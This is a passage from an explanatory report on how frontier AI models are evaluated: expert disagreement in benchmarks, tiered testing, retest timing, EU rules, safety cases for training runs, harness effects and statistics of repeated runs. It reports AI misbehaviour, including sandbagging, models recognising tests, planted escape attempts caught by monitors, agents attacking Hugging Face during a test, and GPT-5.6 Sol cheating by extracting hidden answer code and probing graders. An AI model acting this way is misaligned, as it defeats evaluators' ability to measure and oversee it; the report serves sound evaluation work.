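Some disagreement among experts comes from the test itself. HealthBench is a large collection of medical conversations with AI, along with physicians' verdicts on whether each reply met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in how harshly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

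Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This suggests that supplying details such as a patient's age or medication could reduce disagreement, though probably not by much, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Real patients also leave out such details, and a test that always supplies them can't show how well a model responds without them.

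Other disagreements are about what counts as good care. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had similar training and used the same instructions, but their agreement scores were only 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and researchers usually want at least 0.40. They disagreed most about replies on suicide and self-harm, the topics where a consistent answer would be most important.

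In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings in terms of different clinical approaches, which prioritized safety, keeping the person engaged, or the person's culture. If one psychiatrist gives a reply 5 out of 5 and another gives it 1, the average is 3, a view that neither of them holds. Because only three psychiatrists took part, the study shows that this can happen but not how often.

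Consensus labels can also lose this information. Ten physicians graded items for *ProMedical* (2026), using a tie-breaking procedure that turned each disagreement into a single label. This is reasonable if one of them has misread the case. But if they disagree about how directive a chatbot should be with a suicidal person, the label hides a choice that users and regulators would want to know about.

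The sequence recommended in *Thomson* (2026) helps separate the two situations. Experts annotate independently before they discuss anything, so nobody can follow the most confident person. After the full round, they revisit only selected items. Where they still disagree, the designers could publish the individual ratings and report a separate score for each approach. Kahn and Kohli leave open who should settle such disputes.

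### How consultation goes wrong

The European Commission's research funding call *Assessment methodologies for General Purpose AI capabilities and risks* (HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04) requires projects to involve experts from the social sciences and humanities, and strongly encourages interdisciplinary teams. The research may cover forecasting new capabilities, explaining how capabilities arise, and assessing those that people could misuse.

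In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) sees a "crucial need for domain expertise" in tests of specific risks, for example from cybersecurity experts for cyberattacks and from biologists for biological weapons. Vanschoren also wants multidisciplinary groups to set the thresholds for closer testing and keep the tests up to date. These are the author's views, not the Commission's.

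Manipulation is one of the risks in the study, and evaluating it requires social scientists as much as evaluating biological weapons risks requires biologists. The benchmarks Vanschoren lists for manipulation include OpenAI's MakeMePay, in which one AI tries to persuade another to hand over money. A psychologist would probably ask whether success against a machine predicts success against a person.

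A rule that projects must include experts doesn't ensure that they join early enough to shape the design. A team could invite a sociologist to comment on a finished benchmark and still claim to have involved the social sciences. The researchers in Togo recovered from their bad first questions because they could still change the study. Oduro and Kneese describe a similar problem inside technology companies, where social scientists often work on ethics teams outside or alongside the product teams. Their employers expect them to solve systemic problems without the support they need.

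Experts may also be too alike. Kahn and Kohli point to a framework for evaluating the social impact of generative AI. Nearly 60 domain experts from industry, universities, civil society and government developed it, but the group included no experiential experts. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, required its experts to pass an exam and a trial task, but about 61% came from leading Chinese research institutions and specialist universities. That may not matter much for physics, but it could for law or medicine, where the accepted answer can differ between countries. An entrance exam won't correct for this, since it may only select people who share the examiners' view.

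In hazardous fields, secrecy limits what experts can put in a test and who can check it. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers laboratory methods that someone could misuse but leaves out explicitly hazardous material. A high score is therefore evidence of practical knowledge, but not direct evidence that a model can help with the most dangerous steps. A secret test could include those steps, but few outsiders could then find wrong answers in its key, like those in MMLU. The European call allows teams to withhold results for a legitimate reason, as long as they explain how AI providers, policymakers and others will get access. Having a second group of vetted experts check the questions would also help.

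### Whether AI models could do the work instead

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that manual review can't keep pace with the release of new models. The obvious alternative is to have AI models write the questions and grade the answers.

The case for using a model as the grader is fairly strong. GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench, agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) first compared GPT-4.1's verdicts with physicians' on a sample of 3,000 replies. The model scored 0.707 on a measure that weights "met" and "not met" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1, almost the same as in the original HealthBench study. The paper then used the model to apply 41,180 criteria to 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, which would have taken a physician almost 700 hours at one minute per criterion.

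But this still depended on physicians, whose verdicts were needed to check the grader. Matching human agreement is also a modest achievement when agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as it did in HealthBench. In cases like the suicide replies, a model grader would have to favour one psychiatrist's approach or blend them all, and its scores could look consistent without being any more correct.

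There is less reason to trust models to write or check the questions. Vanschoren warns that many safety benchmarks contain model-written items, which can be unreliable. Gema and colleagues tried using models to find the errors in MMLU. Claude 3 Opus did best, catching 84% of them in one setup, but it also flagged many questions that had no errors. Current models may do much better than these 2024 ones, but a team would need expert-checked questions to find out.

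The cost objection is weaker when a test can reuse the experts' work. For NOHARM, 29 physicians, 23 of them specialists, made 12,747 ratings of 4,249 possible actions. For actions they considered appropriate or inappropriate, the ratings fell within two points of each other 95.5% of the time, which is a looser standard than giving the same rating. The team could then use those ratings to evaluate 45 language models and four clinical AI tools without asking the physicians for new ratings each time. So it makes sense for experts to work on the definitions, harms and scoring criteria and to check a sample of the grades, while a model does most of the grading. The experts need to check the sample again whenever the grading model changes.

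## Choosing which tests to run at each stage

Experts and trial participants are expensive, so no developer can run every test on every version of a model. A sensible approach is to run the tests whose results could change the next decision. The developer can postpone a test if it would go ahead whatever the score.

Suppose a company plans to train Wren, an imagined general-purpose model that will write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The company's own staff will use Wren first, and customers in Europe and elsewhere will follow. One possible schedule looks like this:

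| Stage | Question | Instrument | Who runs it | Decision it informs | What triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Which harms could Wren make easier? | Risk scenarios and scores of similar models | Safety staff and domain experts | Whether to train, and which safeguards to prepare | A new training plan, or an incident with a similar model |
| Training checkpoints | Is Wren nearing a dangerous level, or cheating on its training tasks? | Automated benchmarks and a review of its actions | Training team, with a separate safety team checking | Continue, change or pause the run | Each doubling of training compute, or a surprising result |
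| Internal use | What could Wren do with an employee's access? | Long tasks in an isolated copy of the company's systems | Safety team | Which staff get access, and with which permissions | Wider access or longer tasks |
| Release | Are the remaining risks acceptable with safeguards on? | Hidden benchmarks, red-teaming and an uplift study | Safety team and outside evaluators | Release, restrict or hold back | A new attack that defeats a safeguard |
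| After release | Do people use Wren as expected? | Monitoring and repeated cheap tests | Operations staff and outside researchers | Keep, restrict or withdraw | A serious incident, or six months without a full assessment |
| New tools or more computing time | What can the same model do now? | The earlier long tasks, with the new set-up | Safety team | Whether to switch the change on | Each material change |
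| Fine-tuning (further training for a narrower purpose) | Has Wren gained a dangerous skill or begun to refuse less? | Cheap benchmarks before and after | Fine-tuning team, with the safety team checking | Whether to ship the new version | Each new version |

AI companies' policies typically call for tests during training, before deployment and after deployment, according to an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own.

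The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* summarises an early draft of OpenAI's safety policy, which called for dangerous-capability tests at least every time effective training compute (the amount of calculation, adjusted for improvements in training methods) doubled. If Wren's developer first tests a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) a sixteenth of the way through, this rule adds tests at an eighth, a quarter, a half and the end, so half the training falls between the last two tests. The rule is reasonable if ability rises by a similar amount with each doubling, but it suits post-training poorly, because a little extra compute there can add a new skill.

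Internal use has its own row because employees may give a model access to code, accounts and other machines that no customer would. It can also reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a limited group of staff tried out a model for long-running tasks and saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, began monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. For its Astra model, OpenAI required an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model acts as its developers intend) before wider internal use.

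The last two rows are easy to forget because the model has already passed. But a model that could only describe a cyberattack may be able to carry one out once it has a command line. Fine-tuning for something harmless, such as a friendlier tone, can also weaken a model's refusals. If Wren refused 98% of 500 dangerous requests before fine-tuning and 91% after, the drop would be nearly five times its standard error and very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer should red-team the new version before shipping it.

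### Cheap tests for every model, costly ones for some

Wren's developer might produce a hundred versions in a year. Tiered testing means running cheap tests on all of them and expensive tests only on those that cross a threshold. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are behind the most advanced ones, takes this approach by starting with low-cost evaluations and leaving the thresholds for hazardous capabilities until later.

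What should the threshold be based on? General ability is the obvious candidate, but a model can be mediocre overall and still be useful to an attacker. In the Joint Research Centre study, Vanschoren therefore proposes a "dual trigger" that combines capability benchmarks with safety benchmarks, which look directly for harmful behaviour. The purpose is to help decide which models count as posing "systemic risk" under the EU AI Act, a label that brings extra duties, but a developer could use the same procedure to allocate its own testing budget:

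1. Every model takes a set of cheap benchmarks of general ability. It also takes quick tests for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, meaning that people could no longer reliably direct the model or shut it down. These may use simulated chats.
2. A model moves up a tier if it exceeds the capability threshold or raises a red flag in the quick tests. It also moves up if someone intends it for a high-risk use, such as medical diagnosis or running critical infrastructure.
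3. Models in the second tier face more demanding tests of specific dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Suppose the cheap tests cost $500 per version and the full set costs $200,000 per version. Running the full set on all hundred versions would cost $20 million. Running the cheap tests on all hundred, then the full set on only the 12 that advance, would cost $2.45 million.

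This procedure misses every dangerous version that the cheap tests clear, because the costly tests never examine it. Suppose ten of the hundred versions are dangerous and the cheap tests flag eight of them. Even perfect costly tests could then find only eight, so spending more on them can't raise the overall detection rate above 80%. If they catch 90% of the dangerous versions they are run on, the whole procedure catches 72% (0.8 × 0.9).

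A quick test can give a wrong result if the testers use a poor prompt or give the model no tools, or if the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The quick safety tests in Vanschoren's first tier also cover only manipulation and loss of control, not biology or cyberattacks. A model with modest general scores but training data rich in virology could therefore skip the second tier, unless someone had declared a high-risk use. Adding short tests of virology and hacking would narrow this gap.

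Another remedy is to run the costly tests on a few versions that passed the cheap ones, but a small random sample doesn't help much. In the example, 88 versions stay in the first tier and two of them are dangerous, so a random sample of five would have only about an 11% chance of including either. Choosing versions just below the threshold, or ones that differ most from anything the company has tested before, would probably work better. Lowering the threshold would also help, but each extra version tested would cost $200,000.

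European guidance includes a related shortcut. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the AI Act, which independent experts drafted. Under the text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, developers can skip some duties, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. They must first check three things:

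- They foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on light benchmarks, both of general ability and of the specific risk, are no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible error or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk.
- They know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk.

This rule would be more likely than Vanschoren's first tier to catch the model that is unusually good at virology, because the benchmarks must cover the specific risk. The rule still relies on lightweight tests being accurate, so the Code calls for a wide safety margin to allow for measurement errors.

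### How long to wait before testing again

A developer that tests every six months needs to act before a model reaches the level that worries it, because a later model could pass that level between tests. The growth between tests is:

growth = 2^(t / D)

Here t is the time between tests and D is the time an ability takes to double. The developer must act at the warning level, which is the level of concern divided by the growth.

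The formula can be applied to METR's "time horizon", the length of task that an AI agent completes with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Vanschoren cites a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, although METR later cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version that requires 80% success.

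Suppose Wren's developer decides that a model able to do a 40-hour job alone would need much stronger safeguards. The table shows how low the warning level must be if tests are six months apart, and how low it must be if running the tests and building the safeguards takes another three months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 6 months | Warning level | Growth in 9 months | Warning level with response time |
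|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8-fold | 22 hours | 2.4-fold | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 2.8-fold | 14 hours | 4.8-fold | 8.4 hours |
| 89 days | 4.1-fold | 9.7 hours | 8.4-fold | 4.7 hours |

With a four-month doubling time, the warning level must be about a third of the level of concern, or a fifth if the response takes three months. If tests also understate ability, the developer should lower the warning level further. For instance, if better prompts and tools would raise the measured horizon by half, a warning level of 8.4 hours should drop to 5.6 hours.

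Recent models are close to these levels. METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put it at 16 hours or more. In May, METR warned that its tasks couldn't give reliable measurements above 16 hours. A developer using those tasks could have determined whether a model had reached a warning level of eight hours, but not whether it had reached a level of concern of 40 hours.

The developer can also reverse the calculation to find the next test date. If Wren measures 10 hours today, a successor would reach 40 hours after two doublings, which take eight months at a four-month doubling time. Setting aside three months for the response, the developer should retest within five months. If the doubling time is 89 days, it should retest within about three months.

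All this assumes that capabilities grow smoothly, but they jump when new models are released. A single release could take a developer from below the warning level to above the level of concern, even if the developer tests on a regular schedule. A new release should therefore trigger a test even if none is scheduled.

The trend also describes successive models from the best developers. A copy of Wren that nobody changes won't double its abilities every four months, although people can get more out of it by adding tools, allowing it more computing time or finding better prompts. A developer with an unchanged model can reasonably retest less often than the table implies. But a developer that publishes a model's weights needs a margin for all the improvements of this kind that strangers might make later.

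The biggest assumption is that the length of the tasks a model can complete indicates how dangerous it is. METR's horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time, but an attacker might need a model that works nearly every time, or might need only one success in a hundred attempts. Skill at designing a virus could also double at a different rate from skill at programming. The formula applies to any ability with a steady doubling time, but developers need a separate estimate for each risk, and for many risks nobody has a good one.

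Developers should write down the warning level before they see the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies under the European Code decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must define the criteria in advance. This makes it harder to relax the criteria after a finished model fails to meet them.

### What European rules require

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most advanced ones. Their providers must evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The article doesn't specify a retest interval, so the detail on timing comes from the Code:

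| When | What a company that signs the Code does |
|---|---|
| Throughout development and use | Runs lighter tests at trigger points it has justified in its written safety framework, and monitors the model after release |
| At least two weeks before release, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model | Confirms that framework |
| Before release | Completes a full assessment |
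| By release | Gives its report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator |
| Before releasing a deliberate change that undermines the case for the model's safety | Completes a new full assessment and updates the report |
| At least every six months | Updates the report on its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| At least every 12 months after release | Reviews the framework |

In a full assessment, the company identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and starts again. The tests must be accurate, reproducible and informative about behaviour outside the laboratory, and evaluators must try hard to bring out the model's full abilities. According to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of this testing.

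The lighter tests don't have to meet these standards and can be fully automatic. A company may trigger them based on time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, compute per answer, or what the model can reach. If the results look worrying, the company must test more broadly or deeply, or run a full assessment.

Companies must also include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for improvements after the test, tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, and safeguards that people get round. The warning-level sum covers the first two. The Code gives no number for any of the three, which is sensible because doubling times are so uncertain, but this also lets a company pick a small margin and defend it afterwards.

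A six-month interval would be too long on its own, since task length could grow about threefold or fourfold before the next report. But the rule on deliberate changes covers the most obvious source of growth before it reaches customers. A company may skip the six-month update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The first exception fits the point about an unchanged copy of Wren. Even then, the company must update its report if better testing methods suggest that the earlier assessment was materially wrong.

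The Code has weaker rules before release. Its fixed deadline for a full assessment is the moment a model goes on the market, so a model may get only lighter tests while only employees use it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for European and Californian rules, also puts more emphasis on released models. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks from models evading oversight. The AI Office may also let a company deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report first. Customers could then use a model for three weeks before the regulator has the full report.

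According to the European Commission's text, adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the law. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties. Under the Act, it can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

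To use those powers, the Commission needs people who can run the tests. In July 2025, the experts who led the chapter's drafting urged it to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They had assumed that the strictest duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. However, the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and the drafters cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. If the Commission keeps the threshold, it will need some form of tiering too.

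### Safety cases before training continues

A model can cause harm outside the company developing it before its release, so waiting until then to test it may be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. At least one of the models involved had not yet been released.

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

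Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use safety cases. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and says matching the rigour of those industries will be hard because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

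For Wren, the claim might be that another four weeks of training poses an acceptable risk. The developer could support it with three narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

1. Wren can't reach the internet from its training environment. The evidence is that the latest checkpoint tried to break out and failed.
2. If Wren tried, monitors would notice. The evidence is the share of planted escape attempts that they caught.
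3. Staff could stop the run in time. The evidence is a timed drill.

The document should also state what would end permission to continue, such as a jump in how often Wren recognises that it is being tested. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI's guidelines similarly call for tracking whether models recognise tests and setting thresholds that would block further progress. The guidelines also recommend using checkpoints to attack the training environment, storing records that nobody can edit, and pausing a run automatically when monitors raise a serious alarm. They cover only reinforcement learning, so internal use and release still need their own assessments.

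Before these incidents, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had proposed that developers explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and it counted training as part of development. OpenAI's proposal ties the safety case to the decision whether to continue a training run, which the training team often made under earlier schedules.

A developer deciding whether to continue training has test results only for existing checkpoints, and further training may change the model's capabilities. The developer therefore needs to leave a margin for growth or approve training only for periods short enough that the model can change little. Evidence from a smaller run has the same weakness, since a larger model may do things that the smaller one did not.

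Frequent checks also encourage the training team to tune the model to raise its test scores, so the developer should hide some tests from that team and use them only to decide whether to continue. A company that writes its own safety case has an interest in finding it convincing, especially while expensive chips sit idle.

By November, OpenAI was describing safety cases as part of its practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides OpenAI's work into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet be confident about how the model will behave. As access widens, it relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee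 of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the reviewers are still inside the organisation that developed the model.

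## Running tests on highly capable models

People can use a test score to decide whether to continue a training run or put a product on sale, so they need to know how much of the score is due to the model and how much to the way evaluators ran the test. In 2026, one model scored 63% or nearly 100% on the same set of puzzles, depending on the software around it.

RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects good practices for four stages of evaluation: design, implementation, execution and documentation. The practices are meant to protect external validity, internal validity and reproducibility, each of which evaluators tend to lose at a different stage.

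### Fixing the model version and the harness

When designing a test, evaluators decide what claim the result should support. They also choose the harness, which is the software around the model, including prompts, tools, memory, budget and scoring code. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the harness to the claim. To compare models, evaluators should give them all the same tasks, budget and scoring. To find out what one model can do, they should give it the best tools a capable user would give it.

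Evaluators testing safeguards need whatever tools a determined attacker would build, because tests that use only simple prompts show only how well the safeguards resist simple attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested GPT-5.5, its red-teamers built a custom harness that carried a successful bypass from one turn of the conversation to the next.

A model's name isn't enough to identify what evaluators tested. Some people argued that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traces part of the confusion to two versions of Mythos Preview. Some benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic released to selected partners in April was much stronger.

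The company hosting a model can also affect its results, because some hosts store the model's numbers less precisely to save memory, which can make the model worse. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends comparing a few trial results with the developer's published scores. It suggests using only about two to five questions at this stage, which is enough to catch a serious fault but not a mild one. With five questions, a model that is working properly and normally gets 80% right would still get three or fewer right about a quarter of the time.

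The harness can make a bigger difference than either of these. ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests from the nonprofit ARC Prize, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The score reflects how efficiently a model plays compared with people, so it isn't simply the share of games solved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, gives Astra's scores with two harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

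| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction"). Astra did better with no reasoning effort on the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

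OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why memory matters so much, using the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while cutting its output to about a sixth. OpenAI sells the features it recommends, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra show an effect in the same direction.

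ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other companies' models through the same minimal interface. The 99.9% score shows how well Astra plays when it has the memory features OpenAI designed for it. The higher score seems more relevant for a risk assessment, because OpenAI uses both features in its own products. However, ARC Prize can't see the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves, so evaluators have less to inspect.

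Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on that harness, which is still an eightfold increase.

These choices affect external validity, which Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) define in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*, a RAND working paper, as the extent to which results can stand in for a model's behaviour outside the test. If customers use a model with memory but evaluators test it without memory, the result won't be a good guide to what customers have, however carefully the evaluators score it.

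### Drawing out what the model can do

In the implementation stage, evaluators write the test code and work on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance. They may rewrite prompts, add tools, increase the reasoning effort or allow more attempts. According to research that UK AISI cites, such techniques can improve performance as much as training with five to twenty times more computing power. Evaluators who skip this work may badly underestimate a model's capabilities.

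Test results also depend on how many tokens the model is allowed to use. In UK AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. A refusal also reveals little about a model's ability, so evaluators should record whether safeguards were on and how many refusals affected the score.

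Evaluators can also tune too much. Suppose they try 20 prompts on the same 46 tasks and report the best score. If every prompt had a true success rate of 50% and the results varied independently, the best score would still be about 64% by luck. That score would be too high even for the exact model, harness and type of task tested. This damages internal validity, which Paskov and colleagues define as the extent to which results are true in the test setting and not due to faulty methods.

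The remedy is to tune on one set of tasks and report results on another. The International Network suggests three sets that share no tasks:

1. An exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for seeing how the model behaves.
2. A tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for trying out prompts and settings.
3. An evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final score. Nobody looks at it during tuning.

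These proportions leave few tasks for the final score when a test is small. A team with 200 tasks might use 4 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 46 for the final score. If the model solved half of the 46, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus 14 percentage points. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the number of tasks matters more than the share. A team with thousands of tasks can tune on a small fraction of them, while a team with 200 may do better to use fewer for tuning and more for the final score.

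Some failures come from the test itself. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes a scoring program that requires a file in a particular place when the instructions never mentioned one. METR (2024) separates such "spurious" failures from real ones in its elicitation guidelines. Even during the final test, evaluators may fix the cause of a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They should try to reduce real failures during tuning, but must leave any that remain in the final score.

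This distinction gives evaluators a lot of discretion. Someone who hopes for a high score will find more failures spurious than someone who hopes for a low one. Evaluators can reduce this bias by writing down the criteria before the final run and publishing how many results they changed. The Network describes a stricter approach, preregistration, in which a team agrees on its experiments and even a draft of its report before it gets access to the model.

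### Repeating the runs

A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next. Its "temperature" setting controls how randomly it picks words, but even at zero, the output can change depending on how the provider groups requests together. Evaluators therefore run each task several times in the execution stage.

Long tasks are expensive to repeat. UK AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, UK AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had succeeded in 6 of 10.

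It would be easy to conclude that the model had become twice as good. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual margin of error when there are few runs, shows how uncertain each rate is:

interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With n = 10, the interval is about 11% to 60% for the earlier checkpoint's 30% success rate and about 31% to 83% for the later checkpoint's 60%.

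The two intervals overlap a lot, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether two rates differ, so it is better to test the difference directly. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.37. If the checkpoints were equally good and completed nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap of at least three runs would arise by chance about 37% of the time. These runs alone can't establish that the newer checkpoint is better. If the true completion rates were 30% and 60%, UK AISI would need about 42 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

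The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which is further evidence of improvement because no model had completed it before. Counting steps also helps, because it distinguishes a failed run that reaches step 30 from one that stops at step 2. The earlier checkpoint completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in that round.

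Three successes in 10 runs are enough evidence for some decisions. An attacker who can try again needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 97%. Even at 11%, the low end of the interval, it is about 68%. So a security team has little reason to wait for another 30 runs before taking the result seriously.

The interval reflects only random variation between runs of this one simulation. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders and doesn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but that its performance against well-defended ones was uncertain. Running the same simulation a thousand times would make the interval much narrower, but it wouldn't show how the model would perform against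 a well-defended network.

### Deciding what counts as a success

Evaluators also have to choose how to combine repeated runs into a score. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of attempts. It would score 30% on average, 97% if one success in ten attempts is enough, and 16% if it must succeed in at least three out of five. The second rule suits tests of what an attacker with plenty of time could do, and the third suits tests for a business that needs the model to be reliable. The Network advises choosing the rule that fits what the test is meant to measure and reporting it with the score.

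It is harder to decide what to do when a model gets the right result in the wrong way. METR's 50% time horizon, which depends on how long tasks take a person and not on how long the agent can keep running, shows how much this can matter. METR estimates it by fitting an S-shaped curve to successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, which can be written as:

p(success) = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

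Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%. A few results on the longest tasks can change h a lot, because there is little other data on tasks that long.

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the tests that would grade its work.

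| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | What the treatment assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining tasks give a fair picture |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported | An exploit shows the same skill as a solution |

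These estimates imply very different success rates on a 40-hour task. With b set to 1 for illustration, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would complete the task about 22% of the time, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would complete it about 87% of the time.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. All of them depend on METR having found and correctly classified the cheating. The lowest estimate could be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it without cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval for that estimate extends to more than five years of full-time work. The highest figure is far beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat, so another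 harness might have produced a different rate of cheating.

Counting cheating as failure is still a sensible default for measuring software skills, because an exploit isn't the work the task was designed to test. But Sol's exploits are evidence of a different ability, finding weaknesses in a computer system, so someone assessing cyber risk shouldn't discard them. The best remedy would be to fix the bugs and rerun the affected tasks, although a model may then find new bugs.

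In assessing risk, METR judged that Sol's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models and that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. The time horizon contributed little to this judgement, which METR based mainly on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend.

### Reading the transcripts

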